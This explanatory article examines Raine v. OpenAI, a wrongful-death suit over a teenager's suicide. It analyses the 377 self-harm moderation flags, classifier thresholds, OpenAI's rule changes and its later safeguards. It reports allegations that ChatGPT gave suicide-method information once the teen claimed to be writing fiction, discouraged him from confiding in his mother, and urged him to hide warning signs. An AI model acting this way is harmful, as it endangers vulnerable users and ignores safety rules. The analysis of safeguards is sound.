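# Self-harm flags and the absence of intervention in Raine v. OpenAI

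## The lawsuit and the 377 flagged messages

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention keeps a list of crisis lines in other countries.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is an ongoing wrongful-death lawsuit in California over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student. He died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed the suit in the San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. They sued three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom they could not yet name. One of their central allegations is that OpenAI's own safety software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content, but OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

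The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, contains seven claims. In four of them, the parents allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, pleading each point once as strict liability (which requires no proof of carelessness) and once as negligence (which does). The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, through which the parents pursue claims that Adam could have brought had he lived. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amended complaint alleges OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before Adam died.

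The parents want damages and court orders. The orders would require age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The parents also want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from minors' conversations that it obtained without proper safeguards, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025).

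Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork. Edelson PC quotes his questions about geometry and chemical formulas, and in October he used the chatbot to study California's rules for teenage drivers. By November he was asking about music, martial arts and comics. In late autumn he began writing that he felt lonely and bored, that his dog and grandmother had recently died, and that he felt nothing about it. He asked whether he had a mental illness, and wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him when his anxiety was bad. Fortune (2025) dates his disclosure of suicidal thoughts to December. From January 2025, the lawyers allege, the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, and by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past two in the morning. These chats used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT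 caused his death and told the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

### How a classifier produces a flag

A moderation classifier is a program, separate from the chatbot, that scores text or images for categories of harmful content. OpenAI offers one free to outside developers through its Moderation API, which returns scores for each message a program sends it. *Moderation*, OpenAI's developer guide, describes the process in detail.

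A developer submits a message, an image, or both, and the classifier returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Three of these concern self-harm: content that promotes, encourages or depicts it; content in which the speaker is harming themselves or intends to; and content that gives instructions for it or urges someone to do it. A threshold turns each score into a yes or a no, and the classifier flags any message it judges potentially harmful. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not, and about 0.001 for self-harm. The guide does not list the thresholds, and developers can ignore the flags and apply their own cut-offs to the scores.

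OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current classifier in the same month that Adam started using ChatGPT, and described its scores as calibrated. In a perfectly calibrated system, 30 of every 100 messages that score 0.3 belong to the category. A score is therefore meant to estimate how likely a message is to belong to the category, not how likely its writer is to die, and a joke in lurid words can easily score higher than a quiet goodbye.

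Any threshold will miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. One developer on the OpenAI community forum reported that the word "elimination" in a mathematics query had set off flags for self-harm and violence. A subtler kind of false alarm matters for this case. OpenAI warns that a refusal or another safe reply can also trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject. The company tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

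A missed case is harmful content that gets no flag. Gizmodo reported that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that there had been cases "where content that should have been blocked wasn't". The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is helping people* (2025) quoted the company's explanation that "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing." Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more of these cases but also produces more false alarms. Where to set it depends on what follows a flag, since a needless crisis-line number does a user far less harm than a needless visit from the police.

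Any program that scores one message at a time will miss some cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI staff described an earlier version of the classifier, notes that the meaning of a sentence can depend on its context. "I've decided" is harmless on its own but alarming after three months of messages about suicide and a week of messages about saying goodbye. To catch that, a system has to connect messages across sessions and days, and the developer guide describes no score for a person's history. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI had such technology and could examine patterns across entire chat sessions.

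### The 99.8% figure

Edelson PC writes that, according to "OpenAI's own documentation", the Moderation API can detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy", but the firm cites no document at that point. The figure does not appear in OpenAI's current developer guide, its 2024 announcement of the classifier, or its June 2026 technical sheet. An older version of the documentation may have contained it. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is helping people* repeats the figure but attributes it to the lawsuit. Nobody outside the case can currently tell what test the figure refers to.

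OpenAI's published results look considerably weaker, but they use a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which cannot be converted into an accuracy figure. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the classifier scores 0.841 for self-harm content in text, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches. The area summarises both as the threshold varies, and a perfect score is 1.

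An accuracy of 99.8%, even if correct, would mean less than it seems to, because accuracy is the share of all messages that a classifier sorts correctly, and nearly all messages are harmless. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. On that traffic, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate. They had the same problem when they checked their human labellers' work. Agreement could be "arbitrarily high" because there were so many easy negatives, so they switched to a measure based on precision and recall.

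If a classifier did sort 99.8% of both harmful and harmless messages correctly, it would catch 399 of the 400 self-harm messages expected in a million at the 0.04% rate. It would also flag about 2,000 harmless messages, so five in six flags would be false alarms. But if a user wrote about self-harm in one message out of twenty, about 96% of the same classifier's flags on that user would be correct. A run of flags on one account is therefore strong evidence, even though a single flag on a stranger is weak evidence.

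### What the counts show

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

Of the 377 flags, 196 (52%) scored 50% or less, and only 6% scored above 90%. The threshold for flagging was therefore below 0.5, and a different threshold could have produced a quite different total. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, between about 100 and 263 of the messages would truly belong to the self-harm category. That range probably understates the danger in Adam's case, because calibration holds on average over a broad mix of content, and an ambiguous line from someone who has been writing about suicide for months is more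 likely to indicate a risk of self-harm than the same line from a stranger.

The mentions of suicide are a cruder measure because they only count a word. Some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions presumably come from messages that pointed Adam to a crisis line, since the full name of the American line contains the word. ChatGPT used it about six times as often as Adam did, which shows how much of the conversation the subject took up, but not whether ChatGPT was encouraging suicide or warning against it.

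Flags rose roughly eightfold, from two or three a week to 20, but the share of messages flagged may have stayed level or even fallen because Adam's use also grew. The lawyers allege that he went from "a few dozen" chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a few dozen means 36, he had about 250 chats a week in January and at least 2,100 in April, and flags come to about 1% of chats in both periods. This estimate is rough because the flags start in December and the chats in January, and the lawyers do not define a chat. Elsewhere they write that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, which would put the April share below 0.5%.

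This is a good reason for warning systems to count flags per user. An alarm based on the percentage of Adam's messages that were flagged might never have gone off, because the rest of his conversation grew as fast as the part about self-harm, but his weekly count of flags rose eightfold. A raw count needs some allowance for volume, since heavy users get more mistaken flags. At one mistaken flag per 500 harmless messages, 2,100 messages a week would produce about four, well below Adam's twenty.

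Comparing the percentage with other people's would also have been informative. A share of 1% is about 25 times the 0.04% that Markov and colleagues found. Their sample came from a different service in an earlier period, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Adam's account stood out from ordinary traffic as early as December, when he had only two or three flags a week.

The weekly figures are also hard to reconcile with the total. A steady climb from 2.5 flags a week at the start of December to 20 a week in mid-April adds up to about 210 flags. For the total to reach 377, the weekly number must have passed 20 well before April or gone far above it, or the total must include messages that the weekly figures leave out.

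### The image that scored 0%

Adam uploaded his last image on the morning of his death. The lawyers describe it as a photograph of his preparations, and Edelson PC writes that it scored 0% for self-harm risk "according to OpenAI's Moderation API".

The classifier most likely did examine the picture and found no self-harm content. Some categories cover only text, and the classifier returns 0 for them if a developer sends an image without words, but OpenAI had added image detection for all three self-harm categories in September 2024. The published examples include scores as small as 0.00000007, so the 0% is probably a tiny number after rounding.

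That would be consistent with how automated image moderation performs more generally. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested moderation tools on AI-generated images that human annotators had already judged. The tools had high precision but low recall, meaning they were usually right when they flagged an image but missed a substantial amount of harmful content. The harmful images that came from self-harm prompts mostly showed graphic violence. A photograph that shows no injury is, if anything, harder to catch. The category covers content that depicts, promotes or encourages *acts* of self-harm, and an object in a bedroom is evidence of such an act only in light of what the person has been writing. The Moderation API can score an image together with its text, but the lawyers do not specify whether anyone did that here.

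The zero score supports the family's claim that the product was defective, but it undercuts the idea that OpenAI's software had recognised the danger at the end. The lawyers also write that "the system" correctly identified injuries in photographs Adam had sent in March and on 4 April, but they give no scores for those. GPT-4o can interpret images itself, so that recognition may have happened in the chatbot's replies, without involving the moderation classifier.

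### Where the figures come from

All of this assumes that the numbers are what they appear to be, but the complaint is ambiguous about that. In paragraphs 73 to 77, under a heading about systems that tracked Adam's crisis "in Real-Time", the lawyers write that OpenAI's technology scored every message and image and "ran silently behind every conversation". Matthew Raine (2025) took the same view before a Senate committee on 16 September 2025, when he spoke of people like Adam "whose messages are flagged internally at OpenAI". On this reading, OpenAI recorded the 377 flags in its own logs while Adam was alive.

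Other wording in the same paragraphs suggests that the numbers were calculated after his death. The lawyers introduce them as "the following analysis". They write that conversation-level analysis, if applied to Adam's chats, "would have revealed" warning signs, which is odd wording for an analysis that took place. They attribute the 0% score to the Moderation API, which anyone can use. They also write that OpenAI tracked that 67% of his conversations included mental health themes, but none of the API's thirteen categories covers them, so that percentage must come from another kind of analysis.

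The timing is, to my mind-free arithmetic at least, suggestive.

The original complaint already contained the same figures, which Hendrix quoted on the day the family filed it. Plaintiffs do not normally have a defendant's internal logs when they file, but the family did have Adam's conversations. Their lawyers later shared his account data with the Washington Post, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. They could have scored every message themselves with that data and a free API, though this is an inference that no public document confirms.

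If OpenAI's systems flagged the messages as Adam sent them, the company had a record of his crisis as it unfolded, whereas scores from a later analysis would show only that its technology could have produced one.

If the messages were scored later, the count could also depend on which version of the classifier was used. In a reply to OpenAI's developer forum post *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, one user compared the older default classifier with the new one on the same text. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, and the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. Nobody can reproduce the count of 377 without knowing the version and the threshold. It is also not public whether ChatGPT's internal monitoring used the same classifier that OpenAI offers to developers.

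It is also unclear who wrote the 377 messages, because Edelson PC refers only to "messages", which could mean Adam's, the chatbot's, or both. If the total includes ChatGPT's replies, some of the flagged messages may be responses that urged him to get help, and the mismatch between the weekly figures and the total would be easier to explain. If Adam wrote all 377, they are much stronger evidence of what he was telling ChatGPT.

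OpenAI has not publicly addressed the number. Its post *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) neither confirms nor contests the flags. The post objects that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context" and says OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI's formal answer to the lawsuit was a general denial, according to *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. A general denial disputes a complaint's allegations all at once, so it covers the 377 flags without showing which part of the figure, if any, OpenAI believes is wrong.

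## What happened after a message was flagged

A flag does nothing by itself. Even if the moderation classifier flagged every message in a conversation, GPT-4o could continue as before unless OpenAI had connected the two systems.

A flag could lead to five kinds of action. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post published the day the Raines sued. The table compares those safeguards with what Edelson PC alleges about Adam's chats.

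| Action | OpenAI's description, August 2025 | The parents' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a reply | Classifiers block replies that go against the chatbot's safety training, with stronger protections for minors | OpenAI chose not to use its blocking tools for self-harm |
| Showing a crisis line | OpenAI trains the chatbot to do this | The chatbot did so at times, then carried on |
| Ending the chat | Not mentioned | Never happened |
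| Escalation to a human reviewer | For users who plan to harm others | OpenAI could do this but chose not to for self-harm |
| Referral to someone outside | To the police, for imminent threats to others but not for self-harm | Nobody notified Adam's parents |

OpenAI wrote that the logic for referring users to crisis lines is "built into model behavior", so the chatbot responds to the user's words and doesn't need a flag. The company describes no step in which the classifier alerts the chatbot. A crisis-line referral in Adam's chats is therefore not evidence that a flag led to any action.

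GPT-4o could identify the danger without a flag. According to the lawyers, Adam asked it on 10 March 2025 whether it would consider him suicidal, and it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. But a flag could have triggered steps that the chatbot could not take by replying, such as bringing in a reviewer or alerting a parent.

Blocking is the only action that OpenAI says its classifiers could trigger for self-harm. The company does not say when blocking began or whether it ever blocked a reply to Adam. It was adjusting the thresholds because of missed cases it had acknowledged. The threshold for blocking may well be higher than the one for flagging. If it were 0.9, for example, 354 of the 377 flagged messages would have fallen below it.

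The stronger protections for minors depend on the system having a user's age. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between chats, had recorded that Adam was 16. OpenAI does not say whether facts stored there change what the classifiers block.

The lawyers' central claim, in paragraph 78 of the amended complaint, is that OpenAI's systems "never stopped any conversations with Adam". They used the same words in the original complaint in August. In both complaints, they also allege that no safety device notified his parents or forced a redirection to human help, and that a reasonable system would have alerted "the appropriate authorities".

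In their complaint, the Raines list human review among OpenAI's capabilities, but allege that the company chose not to use those capabilities for self-harm. They do not state outright that no employee read Adam's chats, which they could hardly know without OpenAI's internal records.

### The comparison with copyright

Edelson PC argues that OpenAI already had the necessary tool, because ChatGPT refuses requests for song lyrics or film scripts and stops the conversation. But the firm's examples show only refused requests, not ended conversations. In one, ChatGPT declines to supply the full text of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In another, GPT-4o declines to make an image of a public figure for Adam, then invites him to ask for something else.

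OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025 version), which describes how its models should behave, follows the same pattern. In its sample reply to a request for a paywalled article, the model declines, then asks what information the user is looking for. The lawyers also quote OpenAI's explanation in a copyright case that the system "will stop", but OpenAI goes on to say "it won't provide an answer", which describes withholding a reply, not closing the chat.

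The comparison therefore does not show that OpenAI had a way to end chats and chose not to use it. It does raise the narrower question of why ChatGPT kept refusing when asked for a book but allegedly gave in when asked about suicide methods, when OpenAI's rules called for a refusal in both cases. According to the lawyers, in March the chatbot answered one of Adam's questions with crisis resources, then gave him the information once he said he was building a character.

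Copyright may be easier to enforce than limits on information about suicide. A program can compare a reply with the text of a book, whereas information about suicide can be worded in many ways, and some of it is appropriate in a novel or a medical lecture. But Adam had already told the chatbot that he often fantasised about killing himself, which made the claim that his questions were for fiction much less believable.

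### Whether OpenAI weakened its rules

The amended complaint's main new claim is that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice, first in May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, and again in February 2025, two months before Adam died. The family's press sheet, *News Alert* (2025), argues that this changes the case "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

In guidelines dated July 2022, OpenAI called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Fortune (2023) reported on the guidelines soon after ChatGPT's launch, and Edelson PC reproduces the relevant page. The firm's lawyers read the rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide and call the refusals "hard stops".

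The wording of *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* clearly covers a person who asks for suicide methods, but less clearly one who confides that life feels meaningless, because that person has not requested any content. A catalogue entry describes the document as guidance for fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model replies. Such training makes refusals likely but cannot guarantee them, and it does not close the chat as a hard stop would.

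OpenAI's account also conflicts with the lawyers' claim that the refusal rule lasted until May 2024. The company says it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such users with "supportive, empathic language". It said this on the day the family sued, so it had an interest in saying it, but anyone with saved chats from 2023 could check the claim.

The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) separated rules, which users and developers could not override, from defaults, which they could. "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm" was a rule. The instruction that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" was a default for discussions of mental health, and OpenAI followed it with a reminder of the rule. In *News Alert*, the family's side reverses these priorities and calls staying engaged "the primary directive".

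In one of OpenAI's examples of a bad reply to a suicidal user, the assistant says it is uncomfortable with the subject and proposes another. This suggests that by not quitting, OpenAI meant that the chatbot should not brush people off, which does not require it to answer every question they ask.

The Model Spec is very unlikely to have shaped the first release of GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in the document that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documentation it had already used in training. Those parts might have influenced GPT-4o, but the publication date does not show that the model's behaviour changed that week.

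In February 2025, OpenAI reorganised the document. The self-harm rule had been under the heading on information hazards, beside chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI put information hazards in a new section on "disallowed content" and, as the lawyers say, moved self-harm to another, "Take extra care in risky situations". It also strengthened the advice about staying in the conversation, from "should not" to "should never" change or quit it. In a note added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said the update promoted intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails in place.

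OpenAI kept the ban as a separate entry with the same wording, "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so *News Alert* goes too far in claiming that OpenAI downgraded it to advice about taking care and trying to prevent imminent harm. The advice about imminent harm is in another entry, with examples such as a gas leak. OpenAI also gave the ban platform-level authority, its highest rank, and gave the advice never to quit only user-level authority, so the ban was supposed to take precedence if the two conflicted. Edelson PC acknowledges in the amended complaint that the ban was still there, but calls it ineffective.

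The lawyers also argue that OpenAI told the chatbot to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask users what they meant, and that this made suicidal requests impossible to identify. They blame the rushed launch of GPT-4o for this contradiction. But the May 2024 version of OpenAI's instructions encouraged clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The ban on asking what users meant appears in the February 2025 version, under illicit behaviour rather than self-harm. OpenAI also made the assumption of good intentions subject to its safety limits.

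All three documents called for ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide methods. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules when it gave Adam that information, and again in an exchange the day before he died, which the lawyers attribute to the February rules. Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, and the chatbot allegedly told him that he did not owe anyone survival and offered to help him write them a letter. Under the February rules, the chatbot was supposed to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to convey that people could help.

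This weakens the claim that the rule changes caused those replies, but it offers OpenAI little defence, since its product allegedly failed to follow its own safety rules for months. The parents have a better point about what the rules left out. OpenAI told the chatbot to stay in the conversation and advise the user to seek help, but gave it no way to hand a worsening case to a person. In one of the February examples, a user reports a stranger outside their home, and OpenAI marks a reply in which the chatbot claims to be contacting the police as "Overstepping".

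*News Alert* cites the rise in self-harm language in Adam's chats as evidence that the February change mattered. The share of chats containing it was 1.6% in January, 11% in March and 17% in April. This increase is consistent with the lawyers' theory, but Adam's crisis could also have been getting worse for other reasons, and one person's history is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

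The same figures suggest that the classifier flagged only a small part of what Adam and the chatbot wrote about self-harm. In April, 17% of 300 chats a day contained such language, or about 350 a week, while the lawyers counted more than 20 flags a week. The lawyers do not define "self-harm language", so many of those chats may have been too mild to flag. But the percentages suggest that the subject took up a growing share of his conversations, which the flag counts alone did not show.

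### Test scores and long conversations

A different explanation is that GPT-4o's safeguards worked in short exchanges and failed in long ones. Edelson PC cites the GPT-5 System Card, a report on safety testing that OpenAI published in August 2025. The lawyers say GPT-4o scored 100% on tests involving self-harm instructions when testers sent it a single prompt, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

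A score of 73.5% means the model failed in roughly one conversation in four. If failures were independent, a person who tried five times would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. The gap between the scores measures the effect of conversation length alone only if both tests used equally difficult requests. The card came out four months after Adam's death, so the lower score does not establish what OpenAI knew while he was alive. The lawyers infer from the card that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts.

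In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company said it had learned this "over time", without saying when. In a later post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI described recognising risk that emerges gradually as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

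Edelson PC presents this admission as proof that OpenAI sold a product with a known flaw, but also calls it a distraction, because ChatGPT "often gave no warnings at all, not even in a first exchange". These two arguments do not fit together well. If the chats confirm the second, conversation length cannot explain all of the failures. A check outside the chatbot would also be more important, because a classifier that scores each message separately does not become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

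### OpenAI's account of the chats

OpenAI answered the complaint in court on 25 November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also said that, in the weeks before his death, Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people and they had ignored him. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI also argued he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT.

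The parents' complaint supports part of OpenAI's account. It quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it describes replies with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". The figure of 100 such replies is therefore plausible, and substantial compared with the 213 times Adam mentioned suicide. But it does not show what else those replies contained. The parents' lawyers say the chatbot repeatedly gave information about methods while sometimes adding crisis resources, so the same reply could support both sides' accounts.

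The amended complaint, filed a month before OpenAI's answer, already addressed some of these points. The exchange about building a character could help OpenAI, since it looks like a user getting around a safeguard. But the Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT had suggested the excuse itself by offering to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing.

They also allege that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family. After a difficult conversation with his mother in late March, it allegedly told him that it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave any sign in view. If those quotations are accurate and fairly chosen, they matter more than how often the chatbot recommended help, because they show it steering him away from people who could have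 helped.

OpenAI's argument, as reported, covers what the chatbot told Adam but not what the company did with the flags. Even if the chatbot gave 100 well-judged replies, that would not show whether any flag reached a reviewer or triggered a block.

The full transcripts, which OpenAI filed under seal, would settle some of the dispute over selective quotation and show how often the chatbot recommended help and gave dangerous information in the same reply. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether anyone at the company saw a flag. On 17 December 2025, OpenAI said that the family wanted to keep only a select portion of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest. It is unclear whether the court has since released any of them.

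## What OpenAI has changed since the lawsuit

By OpenAI's account, a self-harm flag could only block a reply when the Raines sued. OpenAI has since changed its systems so that signs of a crisis can also move a chat to a different model, display a crisis line or bring in a human reviewer. For some users, they can also lead to a message to a parent or friend. Signs of a crisis still do not end the conversation.

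| Date | Change | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Some sensitive chats go to a reasoning model | Users who show signs of acute distress |
| September 2025 | Parents can receive safety alerts | Teenagers with an account linked to a parent's |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports retraining GPT-5 on crisis conversations | Users of ChatGPT's default model |
| January 2026 | OpenAI predicts users' ages | Consumer accounts |
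| May 2026 | A chosen contact can receive alerts | Adults who set this up |
| May 2026 | Notes carry warning signs from one chat to the next | Users in rare, high-risk situations |

### Recognising minors and gradual risk

Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026, with the EU to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the system uses how long an account has existed, when the user is typically active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. That list doesn't include what users reveal about themselves in conversation, though it may be incomplete. The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age, which would be a far better signal than the times he was active.

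If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult can reverse a mistake by verifying their age. OpenAI had promised to apply the teen settings whenever it was unsure. That is the right default, because an adult mistaken for a teenager has to take a selfie, while a teenager mistaken for an adult loses the protections and has little reason to report the error.

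As one of those protections, OpenAI said it would train the chatbot not to discuss suicide with teenagers, even in fiction, according to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*. This rule would block the workaround that Adam allegedly used in March 2025, when he said he was building a character.

OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risk that builds up slowly (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats. This addresses the main weakness of scoring messages one at a time, which is that it can miss gradual risk.

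OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but does not say how long. Adam's flags ran from December to April, so if notes expired after a few weeks, the earliest would have been gone by April. The notes only inform the chatbot's replies. OpenAI does not say that they trigger human review or that it counts how often one person raises concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, since a false note could affect a person's later conversations.

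### Changing the replies

A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI said it was beginning to send some chats with signs of acute distress to models such as GPT-5-thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). GPT-5-thinking is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and OpenAI said it applied safety guidelines more consistently.

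OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, so the switch was not a response to their case. Many users were distraught, and some likened the change to losing a friend, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. By May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant.

ChatGPT's referrals to crisis lines no longer depend entirely on the text the model generates. When OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, ChatGPT may display a small message such as "Help is available", with a link to a local service. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* adds that the company does not share conversations with those services, so the user still has to contact them.

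OpenAI published its most detailed measurements on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), which still relied on the same data in September 2026, put that at more than a million people a week. OpenAI cautions that the estimate may shift materially because such chats are so rare that small differences in method change the result.

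The company also reported that its models were getting better at replying to these users:

- In real use, the rate of replies on suicide and self-harm that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped by an estimated 65%.
- Clinicians who rated 630 replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.
- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated grading scored the new GPT-5 at 91%, against 77% for the version before it.

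The first two results are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the starting rates. The third is more informative because it shows that failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which fits the estimate from real use. Roughly one test conversation in eleven still went wrong, although OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures.

Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreement usually hides a difference between models rather than creating one, so it is not a strong reason to doubt the improvement. The raters' ties to OpenAI are a better reason for caution, since they belonged to the company's own network of clinicians, some of whom also wrote ideal replies for it.

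The figures for long conversations are harder to reconcile. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them. In May 2026 it reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%. If that means the share of safe replies rose by 50%, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, because a higher one would have risen past 100%. In that case, either the May test was much harder or the models had become less reliable in between. Either way, the 95% figure doesn't show that OpenAI had solved the problem of long chats.

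### What happens in a parental alert

OpenAI launched alerts for parents on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). The alerts work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept it.

If OpenAI's systems detect potential self-harm in the chats of a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The parent gets a brief description of the type of concern and some advice, but no part of the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

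The security company Bitdefender reported that OpenAI would try to alert parents within a few hours. OpenAI now gives parents no timeframe for the alerts and warns that they are not real-time monitoring. A delay of a few hours would matter little when warning signs build up over months, as they allegedly did in Adam's chats, but it could be too long on the night of a suicide.

The alerts do not cover any teenager who has not linked an account, including one who opens a second account in secret. They also stop if the teenager unlinks, although OpenAI tells the parent. People who use ChatGPT without logging in have no account to link, and OpenAI offers them stricter blocking instead. The link ends automatically when the teenager turns 18.

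Adults have had a similar option since 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets them nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Human reviewers then decide whether to send a short notice, and OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour.

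The trusted contact feature is not available in shared workspaces, such as those for businesses and universities. OpenAI also says in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that a chat goes to human review only if ChatGPT has first warned the user that it may notify their contact. An adult who has not named a trusted contact therefore seems to get no human review for suicide risk.

### Contacting the police

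On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy given "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reports that within weeks Altman was considering an exception for young people. OpenAI then said it would try to contact a minor's parents if the minor was in distress, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. When it launched parental controls, OpenAI was still working out how and when to contact the authorities.

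The position for adults has changed little. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI said it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others, but that in the most serious cases of self-harm ChatGPT directs the user to seek emergency help. In its current guidance on parental controls, OpenAI tells parents to call the emergency services themselves and does not mention the last resort it announced for minors in 2025.

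The low rate of suicide among users who show warning signs explains some of this caution. Altman feared that as many as 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before taking their own lives. Even if all of them were among the million or more users with explicit warning signs, they would make up only about one in 700. If the police were sent to everyone the system detects, most of their visits would be to people who were not about to die. The low rate is not a reason to avoid referring the few cases that a trained reviewer considers imminent.

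### Checks by outsiders

Journalists and others have tried some of these safeguards, but on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's own tests. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked into how users learn about Trusted Contact. Neither Chatterjee nor several other users had seen a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When the colleague asked by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that the feature belonged to another app.

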